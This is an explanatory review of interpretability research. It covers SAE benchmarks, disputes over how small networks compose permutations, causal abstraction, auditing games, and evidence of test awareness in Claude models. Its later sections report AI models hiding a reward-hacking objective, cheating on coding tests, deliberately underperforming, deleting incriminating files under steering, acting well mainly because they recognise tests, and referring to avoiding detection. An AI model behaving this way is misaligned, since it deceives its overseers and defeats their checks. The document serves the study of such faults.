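*AxBench*, a broader comparison by Wu, Arora and colleagues at Stanford (2025), tested methods on detecting a concept in text and on steering a model to include it in its answers. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, so each had a supposedly matching SAE feature. Methods that needed training data received 72 texts with the concept and 72 without it, all generated by language models.

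For steering, another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5. A single zero makes the whole score zero, so a model that talked about a bridge whatever the user asked would do badly.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0–2) |
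|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | Not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature chosen by its Neuronpedia label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |

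The difference in means, about the simplest method possible, takes the average activation on texts with the concept, subtracts the average on texts without it, and uses the result as a direction. It beat SAEs on both tasks, but an ordinary prompt steered the model far better than either method.

The two SAE rows show that wrong labels caused most of the poor detection. When Wu and colleagues used the training texts to choose a feature, detection rose from 0.695 to 0.917 with no change to the SAE. Choosing features this way didn't improve steering, so a feature that detects a concept doesn't necessarily steer the output toward it. Linear probes show this more clearly, since they were among the best detectors but steered worse than SAEs. The detection test was also rather easy. Counting words scored 0.914, because texts that a language model writes about a concept tend to use predictable words.

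### Replies from supporters of SAEs

Probing results provide little evidence for the reply that the tests used poor SAEs and that better training will fix them. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that was not statistically significant.

There is better evidence that researchers had chosen the wrong features. In 2025 Arad and colleagues proposed ranking features by their effect on the model's output instead of by the inputs that activate them, and reported that this made steering two to three times as effective. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, then returned to AxBench and labelled features differently. They used posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag questions with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features that fired in posts with a given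 tag and seldom in others. The resulting features steered Gemma 2 9B about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline on several forums, but prompting remained better.

Jørgensen and Hansen call their paper a partial rebuttal, which is fair. It shows that Gemma Scope contains features that steer much better than the AxBench scores suggest. But they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas AxBench set its concepts in advance. Prompting also scored higher with the new labels, so their concepts may have been easier. The LoRA score came from AxBench's concepts, not theirs. Their method also needs labelled data, so it gives up one of the main advantages of SAEs. They don't recommend steering with SAEs in products, because it damages the model in a controlled way. They think it is useful in research, where steering can confirm that a label describes what a feature does.

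Other supporters argue that the comparisons test SAEs on the wrong task. A probe or a difference in means requires someone to name a concept and collect examples of it. An SAE needs neither, so it might reveal something nobody thought to look for. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this difference. Peng and colleagues base their argument on it in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). They accept the negative results on detection and steering but argue that SAEs are still useful for exploration.

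Kantamneni and colleagues had already tried this kind of exploration, with mixed results. One SAE feature appeared to fire on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a well-known grammar dataset had labelled as correct. Three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences and disagreed with about a quarter of the labels. In another dataset, the feature that best separated human writing from ChatGPT's fired mostly on punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a classifier could tell them apart without learning anything about style.

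Both were real discoveries about the data, but the researchers also found both problems when they went back to ordinary logistic regression. The SAE still had some advantages. Its single feature was considerably more accurate than logistic regression on the mislabelled sentences, and an SAE can list several separate features that predict an answer, while a simple classifier gives only one direction. Neuronpedia also supplies ready-made labels for SAE features. The researchers checked the baselines after learning from the SAE what to look for, so the experiment doesn't show which method would have found the problems first.

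The strongest evidence in favor of SAEs comes from text analysis. In 2025, Movva, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on text embeddings to suggest hypotheses about a dataset, such as what makes some headlines more popular than others. They reported that their method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as rival methods. This supports the claim that SAEs are useful for discovery, but the discoveries are about collections of text, not how language models work.

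### Shared benchmarks

Researchers used to test each new method on tasks of their own choosing, which made results hard to compare. SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, is one of two benchmarks from 2025 designed to address this. It evaluates SAEs on eight measures. Some assess the SAE itself, such as the accuracy of its written explanations, and others test its use, for instance in removing knowledge from a model. One task involves editing facts about cities. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people in Paris speak French.

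Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs and found that better reconstruction scores didn't reliably mean better results in practical use. Matryoshka SAEs, which train small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, scored slightly worse than other designs on the traditional measures but were clearly the best at keeping concepts separate. They were also among the designs that recovered only 7–9% of the true features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. That experiment may have put them at a disadvantage, because its features were independent of one another, while nested dictionaries are designed for cases where one concept is part of a broader one.

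The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller and colleagues, covers more than SAEs. One part measures how well a method finds the components and connections that a model needs for a task, such as indirect object identification. The best methods on this part estimated each connection's effect from gradients or learned which connections to delete. The other part measures how well a method finds where a model stores an intermediate value, such as the digit carried in an addition. Distributed alignment search, which uses labelled examples to train a direction for patching, performed best on this part, while SAE features did no better than the model's own neurons. These results came more than a year before Cammarata's essay renewed interest in neurons.

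Some researchers object that benchmark rankings can't measure understanding, since nobody knows the right explanation of a language model. If the designers of a benchmark train a model in the normal way, they can't be sure which algorithm it learned. They can instead force it to use an algorithm they know, but a method that succeeds on that model may fail on models trained normally. Researchers who aim for a higher score may therefore improve on the benchmark without understanding models any better.

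The experiments with random SAEs give this objection some support, because SAEs with random parts nearly matched fully trained ones on two SAEBench tests, single-feature detection and fact editing. To make the scores more informative, Korznikov and colleagues propose that anyone who presents a new SAE design also train frozen versions of it and report how far the full version outperforms them.

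## When two explanations fit the same network

Researchers can test their explanations carefully and still disagree about the same network. This happened with small networks that learned to combine permutations, or rearrangements of a set of items. Two groups published conflicting peer-reviewed accounts at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one in 2023 and one in 2024. A third group then concluded that each account described part of the mechanism.

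### Shuffling five cards

A permutation of five items is like a shuffle of five cards. There are 120 possible shuffles, and doing two in a row always has the same effect as a single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the one that results from doing both. There are 14,400 possible inputs, and the network has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. Nanda had already reverse-engineered a network that does modular addition, a simpler task of the same kind.

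Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Nanda gave the first account in *A Toy Model of Universality*. They argued that the network converts each shuffle into a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplies the two matrices. The simplest matrix has five rows and five columns, with a 1 marking where each card goes and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. To score a candidate answer, the network multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate, then adds up the diagonal, which counts the cards that end up back where they started. The right answer scores 5, and a wrong answer scores at most 3, because no shuffle leaves exactly four of five cards in place. The network in their main experiment used a version with four rows and four columns, whose scores are one lower. It also used a single number that records whether a shuffle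 amounts to an even or an odd number of swaps.

The evidence looked strong. The two patterns that the algorithm predicts accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores. The embeddings contained almost nothing except the two sets of matrices, and the researchers could recover the products of those matrices from the hidden layer almost exactly. When they ablated the part of the activations that held the product of the larger matrices, the network's error rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Ablating the parts they considered noise did no harm. But they didn't work out in detail how the neurons multiply the larger matrices.

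Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except for the even-or-odd number. They noticed instead that each neuron's input took only a few distinct values, which depended on the shuffle's coset. A coset is a set of shuffles that are alike in one respect, such as the 24 that move the card in place 5 to place 1.

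One of their example neurons checks whether the combined shuffle belongs to that coset. The first number in the neuron's sum depends only on where the first shuffle moves the card in place 5. The second number depends only on where the second shuffle gets the card it moves to place 1.

| Place | First shuffle moves the card from 5 to here | Second shuffle moves a card from here to 1 |
|---|---|---|
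| 1 | −4 | 4 |
| 2 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | −2 |
| 5 | 4 | −4 |

The numbers cancel exactly when both shuffles involve the same place, which means that the card travels from 5 to 1. The neuron then does not fire. If the sum is positive, the neuron fires, and if it is negative, a partner neuron with the signs reversed fires. In either case, the card did not end up in place 1. With a detector for each of the 25 combinations of starting and finishing place, the network can find the answer by elimination.

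Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on this task. In 126 of them, accuracy did not change when they removed every neuron that didn't fit the coset pattern. They also tested the mechanism by reversing the signs of the two numbers. Reversing one sign should break the mechanism, and it reduced accuracy to 0%. Reversing both should not, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which lets one neuron replace a pair, the error fell. They considered this strong evidence because the matrix account does not predict it.

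It is hard to tell the two accounts apart by looking at the network's output. If all the detectors fired equally strongly, each candidate's score would be a constant plus the number of cards it puts in the right place, and the matrix algorithm also counts these cards. Stander and colleagues therefore argued that much of the evidence for matrices supported cosets equally well.

### What both accounts left out

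Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that explains both sets of observations. The compact matrices act on a four-dimensional space, and each matrix rearranges five evenly spaced points in that space just as the corresponding shuffle rearranges the cards. A neuron's input depends on where a shuffle sends one of these points, measured along a fixed direction. The input can therefore take only five values, which is the coset pattern. These values are also combinations of the matrix's entries, which is the pattern Chughtai and colleagues had found.

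Both groups had described individual neurons correctly, but neither had explained how the neurons work together. In the third account, the network needs a neuron for every ordered pair of points, so five points require 25 neurons. This explains why networks in *A Toy Model of Universality* learned one set of four-by-four matrices more often than another of the same size. The less common set needs at least ten points, and so at least 100 neurons.

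Wu and colleagues also used a stricter test, called a compact proof. They turned an explanation into a program that guarantees a minimum accuracy for a network without running the network on every input. If the explanation is right, the program can take shortcuts and still give a guarantee close to the network's true accuracy. They trained 100 networks. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while the program based on their own explanation took 0.75 seconds. That program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but it guaranteed nothing for roughly half, many of which did not fit the explanation. The program based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. This doesn't refute the coset explanation, because Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst case for everything it left unspecified.

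They then repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results pointed in the same direction. The interventions could have exposed a bad explanation, but the coset account's success on them was weaker evidence than it had seemed.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if the data and the assumptions allow only one set of values for its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests in mechanistic interpretability similarly allow only one explanation. They chose networks small enough for a computer to list the possible explanations.

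Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical steps in many ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first", then output 1 if either is true.

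The researchers tried two strategies. In the first, they looked for circuits and then for their meaning, as in the work on the circuit that picks the right name in GPT-2. They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. On average, there were about 536 ways to label a circuit's neurons as logical steps that matched their activations. In the second strategy, they started with an algorithm and looked for places in the network where swapping activations had the effect expected from the algorithm. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

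That makes more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons, most of them incompatible with each other. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy, and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. No network had exactly one explanation under the first strategy, and fewer than 2% had exactly one under the second. Training a network on up to four logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity.

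These counts exaggerate the problem for practical work. XOR has only four inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so even a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. Circuits that differ by a single connection also count separately. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may be different, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears at a larger scale. They found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

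### Causal abstraction and its limits

The second strategy rests on causal abstraction, a theory that Geiger and others have developed as a foundation for the field. Under this theory, a simple algorithm correctly describes a complicated network when the network's internal states map to the algorithm's variables and an intervention on the network has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm.

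For example, suppose a network receives four objects and should answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm has a variable for whether the first pair matches. Given red, red, blue and green, the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "no". A researcher then takes the part of the network that supposedly holds this variable and replaces its activations with those from an input whose first pair doesn't match. In the algorithm, neither pair now matches, so the answer changes to "yes", and the network's answer should change too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree.

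A variable may not correspond to a particular group of neurons, so researchers often transform the activations first, swap part of the result and transform it back. The general theory doesn't require the transformation to be linear, but researchers usually allow only linear ones, such as rotations, because they assume that features are directions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, the theory counts any algorithm that solves the same task as a network as a correct description of that network. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also be large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order. Language models come close to meeting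 these conditions. Since the activations still contain the whole input, a complicated enough transformation can compute the algorithm's answer itself and then set activations that make the network output it.

The theorem shows that such a transformation exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples, so Sutter and colleagues also trained transformations. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and a simple algorithm for the name task that checks only the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear transformation, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models perfectly on test sentences, although those models can't do the task. The same concern arises when sparse autoencoders find readable features in random networks.

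In one version of the matching task, they tested an algorithm that copies the first object before calculating the answer, and it scored only about 50% with every kind of transformation. They attribute the low score to transformations that were still too weak, since the network does appear to keep the information.

### Restricting the choice, or accepting several explanations

Restricting the test to linear transformations avoids the theorem's conclusion, and it also made the test informative in the Pythia experiments. Linear transformations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task. But a linear test can miss anything a network represents non-linearly. Researchers have reported non-linear representations in small recurrent networks and, more controversially, in a model trained on the board game Othello. *How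 Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) states that no variable in a pretrained large language model was then known to both affect behaviour and have a non-linear representation. Neuroscientists similarly disagree about whether linear mappings from brain activity to models are too permissive or too restrictive.

The restriction doesn't make explanations unique either. Méloux and colleagues did not let their algorithms' variables share any neurons, and still found 159 matches. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) accepts that an algorithm can match a network in several ways, and uses simplified descriptions to compare the circuits of different networks.

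Another option is to prefer the simplest explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation for having one extra neuron, and in their experiments simplicity did not single out one explanation. Sutter and colleagues point out that researchers using probes had the same argument years earlier, because a complex probe may learn the answer itself instead of finding it in the activations. Those researchers proposed limiting how much a probe could memorise, or reporting its accuracy with its complexity, but never agreed on a solution.

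Using a simple transformation can still help when comparing a trained network with a random one. In the largest Pythia model, the most complex transformation worked throughout training, while the simpler ones worked only later. A match therefore deserves more confidence if a simple transformation finds it only in the trained network than if it merely has a perfect score.

Philosophers of science have long debated whether there must be one right explanation. Explanatory pluralists hold that the world is too complex for a single account, and that different explanations can be right for different purposes or levels of detail. A description of a network's algorithm does not compete with a description of the neurons that carry it out. Others take a pragmatic view and judge explanations by what people can do with them, so several explanations are acceptable if they all predict and control behaviour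 well enough. Méloux and colleagues cite Bas van Fraassen and Peter Achinstein, among others, for this view.

Pluralism settles fewer cases than it may appear to. Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations with the same purpose and the same kind of simplification, so the 45,000 explanations do compete with one another. This situation is best compared to what philosophers call contrastive underdetermination, in which the evidence is not enough to determine which of several competing theories is correct. For example, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian equations make identical predictions about the same mechanical system but involve different underlying quantities, and physicists use whichever is more convenient.

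Interpretability researchers can do the same only if their explanations also make the same predictions in every case that matters. Two explanations that match on all the test inputs may make different predictions about an unusual prompt, or about the model's behavior after someone edits the weights. The pragmatic view also needs a definition of success. Lan and colleagues note that a method for steering a model may "work" on a benchmark that leaves out the situations where it fails. The pragmatic view is reasonable for a narrow, thoroughly tested use, but it gives much less support to the claim that a model will behave safely in new conditions.

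### Proposed standards

Méloux and other colleagues have also proposed treating interpretability as statistical inference. According to Lan and colleagues, this means researchers should report how uncertain an explanation is and test it against explicit alternatives. Such tests would have addressed the main weakness in the dispute about shuffles. Stander and colleagues compared their account with the matrix account, but nobody had first checked whether the interventions would give different results if the coset account were false. A measure of uncertainty would have helped less, because both groups had already trained many networks and found the patterns they described in almost all of them.

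Lan and colleagues open their paper with this dispute and blame it partly on inconsistent methods. That is not quite right, since Stander and colleagues copied the task and the network exactly. Lan and colleagues propose a shared platform for replications and negative results, where researchers could also criticise published work at any time. The platform would record the assumptions behind each claim and notify the claim's followers if one proved false. Over time, users would turn the advice that holds up into guidelines.

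With such a platform, others could have learned sooner that Stander and colleagues had failed to find matrix multiplication, and been saved some of the extensive effort of working out why the two accounts differed. The groups were already in contact without one. Stander and colleagues thank Chughtai for helpful discussions and Nanda for telling them to "not hold back for fear of offending [him]". Better reviewing could not have replaced the discovery of the five points either. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the platform has no active users yet. They mention one existing project with a related aim, Second Look Research, which produces open replications of interpretability and AI safety studies.

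Barez and colleagues propose a common framework for evaluating mechanistic claims on five dimensions, and a protocol that combines them. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect explanations as one risk of using interpretability for safety. A shared framework would have made the two accounts easier to compare, but it would have revealed what they had in common only if it covered how the neurons work together as well as whether each one fits the description. The framework only appeared in 2026, so researchers have had little time to try it.

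Researchers have applied only one of these standards, compact proofs, to the dispute, and they found that all three explanations were incomplete for some networks. Other researchers have used compact proofs on networks that find the largest of four numbers or do modular addition. Wu and colleagues recommend using them alongside interventions, because a tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation and a failed intervention is strong evidence against one. Their program is faster than checking every input, but its running time still grows in proportion to the number of possible inputs, and a language model has far too many for the program to be practical.

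## Tests on practical tasks

A company deciding whether to release a model wants to know whether looking inside it reveals faults that ordinary testing would miss. It may not care which of several explanations of a circuit is right. Researchers have mostly studied whether such faults can be found by planting faults in models and letting auditors search for them.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a fault, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known game in 2025. They gave a model an objective connected with reward hacking and trained it to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means earning a high score in training without doing what the developers wanted. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors found the objective.

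The model had dozens of habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions, and the auditors had to work out the one motivation behind them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that some interpretability tools could help an auditor win this game, but only by helping to trace the habits back to the training data that caused them. An auditor who has that data might find the same documents with a text search. In a real case, the relevant data might be extremely rare or might not exist.

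People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent and built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B for it to audit. Each had one of 14 faults, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model, then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

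The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0% without access to the model's internals. This tool had the model continue plain text instead of answering a user, and a second model supplied many varied openings. Text completion was no better than chat when the agent had to write the openings itself, so the improvement depended on the second model's openings.

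The five internal tools were a sparse autoencoder (SAE), two kinds of steering, activation oracles and the logit lens. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The logit lens applies a model's final output step to the activations of an earlier layer, to see which words the model already favours there. How much these tools helped on average depended on how the researchers had planted the fault and how they had trained the model not to confess it:

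| How the model learned the fault | Training against confession | Internal tools compared with chat alone |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing the fault | Weaker | 46.9% against 40.2% |
| Example conversations | Weaker | About the same, near 34% |
| Documents describing the fault | Stronger | 3.5 points worse |
| Example conversations | Stronger | 3.8 points worse |

These averages include steering towards honesty, which cut the agent's overall success to 22.3%. Steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time following these up. But SAEs and the logit lens also gave little benefit for any type of model.

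SAEs did make a clear difference in one case. The agent found a model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 when SAE features about AI governance prompted it to ask about the subject. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 runs and two of the prompting tools in 15. In another case, the model cheated on coding tests. The SAE showed features for the input format of programming contests, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and missed the fault. A more capable agent might have used the clue, so these results partly reflect the agent's ability.

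Behavioural methods can fail too. In 2025, Taylor and colleagues ran a game in which auditors who could only observe models' behaviour failed to identify those that deliberately underperformed on tests. This is a reason to want internal tools for detecting deliberate underperformance, but it doesn't show that current tools would detect it.

### Putting activations into words

SAEs and attribution graphs produce output that a trained researcher has to interpret. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, produce sentences instead. Anthropic makes three copies of a language model. The first stays unchanged and supplies the activations, the second learns to turn an activation into a short text, and the third learns to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.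 An SAE also encodes an activation and then rebuilds it, but it uses a list of active features in place of the text.

Anthropic tested NLAs on its earlier auditing game, but made the task harder by not giving the auditor the training data. Anthropic reported that the auditor found the hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts with NLAs and in less than 3% without them, even with other interpretability tools. The results don't show how well the best prompting tools from *AuditBench* would have done on the same model.

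The descriptions can also be wrong. In one example that Anthropic published, an NLA reported phrases like "Wearing my white jacket" that were not in the text. The training method allows this, because a description can lead to roughly the right activation even if some of its details are false. A reader can check a quotation against the transcript, but has no similar way to check a description of the model's reasoning. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. NLAs also take a lot of compute, since they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they describe, so running them over every token of a long transcript is impractical.

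The closest example to an ordinary commercial use is the debugging of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in other languages. Anthropic reports that NLAs helped its researchers trace the problem to training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

A simpler method might have worked here too. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) described this bug and three other published NLA cases to two older Claude models, without mentioning the causes, and asked for five possible explanations. For the language bug, the right cause was among the first three guesses in all ten attempts by Claude Opus 4.1 and in six out of ten by Claude Opus 4.5. In the other three cases, it was among the first three at least eight times out of ten. An engineer would still have to find out which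 guess was right, and the NLA may have saved some of that work. But these cases do not show that the NLA suggested anything a person would not have thought of.

### Faults that nobody planted

Auditing games can make tools that examine a model's internals look more effective than they are. Training a model on a narrow set of examples tends to leave traces in its activations that are unrelated to the current conversation. For instance, if a model is hiding a secret word, an auditor can look at the concepts active just before it replies and pick out the one that nobody has mentioned. A fault that arose in ordinary training may not leave such traces.

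Planted faults can also make a tool look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, such as one for when to buy a car. The original training had taught the models to answer with a single "yes" or "no", and they had become worse at general conversation. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method, using pairs of better and worse answers. The more a model's general knowledge and conversation improved, the more the logit lens improved at revealing its rule. This is a correlation, but it means that a tool's score in an auditing game depends partly on how carefully someone trained the model.

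Karvonen and colleagues studied surprising answers that models gave to real users' questions, not planted faults. They edited the questions to find out what had caused the answers. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function that returned random numbers from 2 to 11. It got the upper limit wrong in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30, so the names had caused the mistake.

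The researchers used these experiments to build a test of 1,294 claims about Gemma, which were evenly split between true and false before the final quality checks. Each claim was that a particular edit would change how often the model behaved in a certain way. Claude Opus 4.8 read the transcript and estimated how likely the claim was to be true, either alone or with the help of an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE.

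None of the three tools helped overall. Across the settings the researchers tried, the tools changed the AUC by between −0.012 and +0.004, and each difference was small enough to be chance. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either, and another AI system searched overnight for better prompts and settings without improving the results. The tools changed some answers, but they misled Claude about as often as they helped. Their output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. The NLA's text stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the true claims.

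All four researchers had worked on activation oracles, and three of them on NLAs, so they had reason to hope for a better result. The test was narrow, though, because Claude could read activations but not change them, which ruled out steering and activation patching. Anyone who can run the model can also answer such questions by editing the prompt. The researchers see the test as a stand-in for cases where no clean edit exists, such as working out whether a model behaved well because it had recognised that it was being tested.

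### Did Claude Sonnet 4.5 behave well because it recognised the tests?

In one test before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic gave the model 100 invented scenarios designed to get it to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. The model did nothing wrong in any of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test. Anthropic therefore faced the question of whether the model behaved well because the scenarios looked like tests, in which case it might behave differently with real users.

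Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model, describes how researchers used an SAE to compare the finished model with a version from earlier in its training. On the tests for misconduct, features for fake, suspicious or fictional content were among those whose activity had grown most. The researchers then steered the model away from ten SAE features and four directions they had found more simply, by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another. For example, one prompt described an AI "undergoing testing" and the other an AI having a conversation.

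Steering away from any of these directions made the model mention tests less often. For some directions, the model also began to misbehave, in up to 8–9% of the scenarios, though the rate was 5% or less for most. Steering away from ten randomly chosen SAE features with the same strength produced no misconduct, so the misbehavior was not simply the result of disturbing the model. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, had misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios without steering.

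In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete incriminating files and did not mention a test. When researchers steered it away from the "testing" direction, it deleted them. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it. But the steered model also skipped its usual discussion of whether deleting the files would be right, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning.

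The effect depended heavily on the test. Steering raised misconduct from zero to a few percent at most in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and had no effect in scenarios about financial crime. Anthropic couldn't rule out that some of the directions contained information about ethics as well as tests. In unsteered runs of the earlier version, the features only weakly predicted whether the model would misbehave.

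These experiments, which outsiders cannot repeat, changed Anthropic's assessment. The company concluded that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests, and called for more realistic ones. It also noted that even the steered model did no worse than its predecessor. Based on all its alignment tests, Anthropic still judged the model very likely to be among the most trustworthy yet released.

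Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has cited the study as a model of useful interpretability. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) credited the subtraction of one prompt's activations from another's, not the field's long effort to reverse-engineer networks. But Anthropic also steered with SAE features. When it repeated the experiment in longer automated conversations, two directions increased several kinds of bad behaviour: one SAE feature and one prompt-pair direction. The simpler method therefore did about as well as the complicated one, with the advantage that it doesn't require training an SAE. Nanda finds SAEs useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for, but his team's comparisons had favoured simpler methods for known concepts.

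Another difficulty is that the model's suspicion may have come from its training. Anthropic states that the 100 scenarios closely resembled ones it had used to train the model. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn said that, as he understood it, Sonnet 4.5 had learned to recognise tests mostly from the fine-tuning meant to make it behave well. If so, the model may have recognised a familiar type of exercise, and its behaviour there is weak evidence of how it would act in situations unlike any in its training.

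### Internal evidence in the assessments of 2026

In 2026 Anthropic added NLAs to its pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It reports that in a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, the descriptions showed signs 16% of the time that Claude suspected it was being tested, although it never said so. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai. A programming problem differs from an ordinary chat in many ways besides being a test, so real coding requests would make a better comparison. After Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions also referred to avoiding detection. *White-Box Interpretability*, a third-party summary of the methods used on that model, lists SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation"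 and "avoiding suspicion".

Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, and that its outputs expressed suspicion of being tested far more often than those of earlier models. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour, but called the trend worth watching. The internal evidence here seems to serve mainly as a warning about how far to trust the behavioural tests.

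Redwood Research, the safety organisation that had given up interpretability a few years earlier, criticised the assessment of Mythos Preview. It argued that the auditing games Anthropic cited were not clearly representative of the real assessment, and that they had failed to catch a deliberately misaligned test model of similar ability. It also pointed out that if Mythos Preview had become misaligned, the assessment would have been less reliable than the other evidence suggested. Redwood thinks other developers' assessments have the same problems, often to a worse degree.

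Karvonen and colleagues add that companies use these tools on questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model had an unspoken suspicion or was thinking about its grader. They note that the system cards for Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 mostly present such findings with hedges. The hedges are needed, given how the same kinds of tools performed on questions with known answers.

### Words a model is ready to produce

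In July 2026 Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They developed the Jacobian lens to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how an activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts. If a direction in the activations tends to make the model more likely to produce "France" later, the lens labels that direction "France". Unlike the logit lens, it therefore accounts for what the later layers usually do.

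Gurnee and colleagues call the representations found in this way the J-space. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still conversed normally and grammatically but lost what the company calls its "higher-order cognitive functions". Because this result comes from an intervention, it is stronger evidence than a plausible description alone. But Anthropic says that most of what a language model does, including recalling simple facts, doesn't involve the J-space, so an auditor using the lens could miss a fault in those processes.

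The paper compares the J-space to the "global workspace" in a theory of how some information in the human brain becomes available for speech and deliberate thought. Anthropic invited experts to respond, including the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory (*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*). In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the two say they exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the paper's authors and that the paper changed partly because of their questions. Their commentary was therefore closer to a review by invited colleagues than to an independent test.

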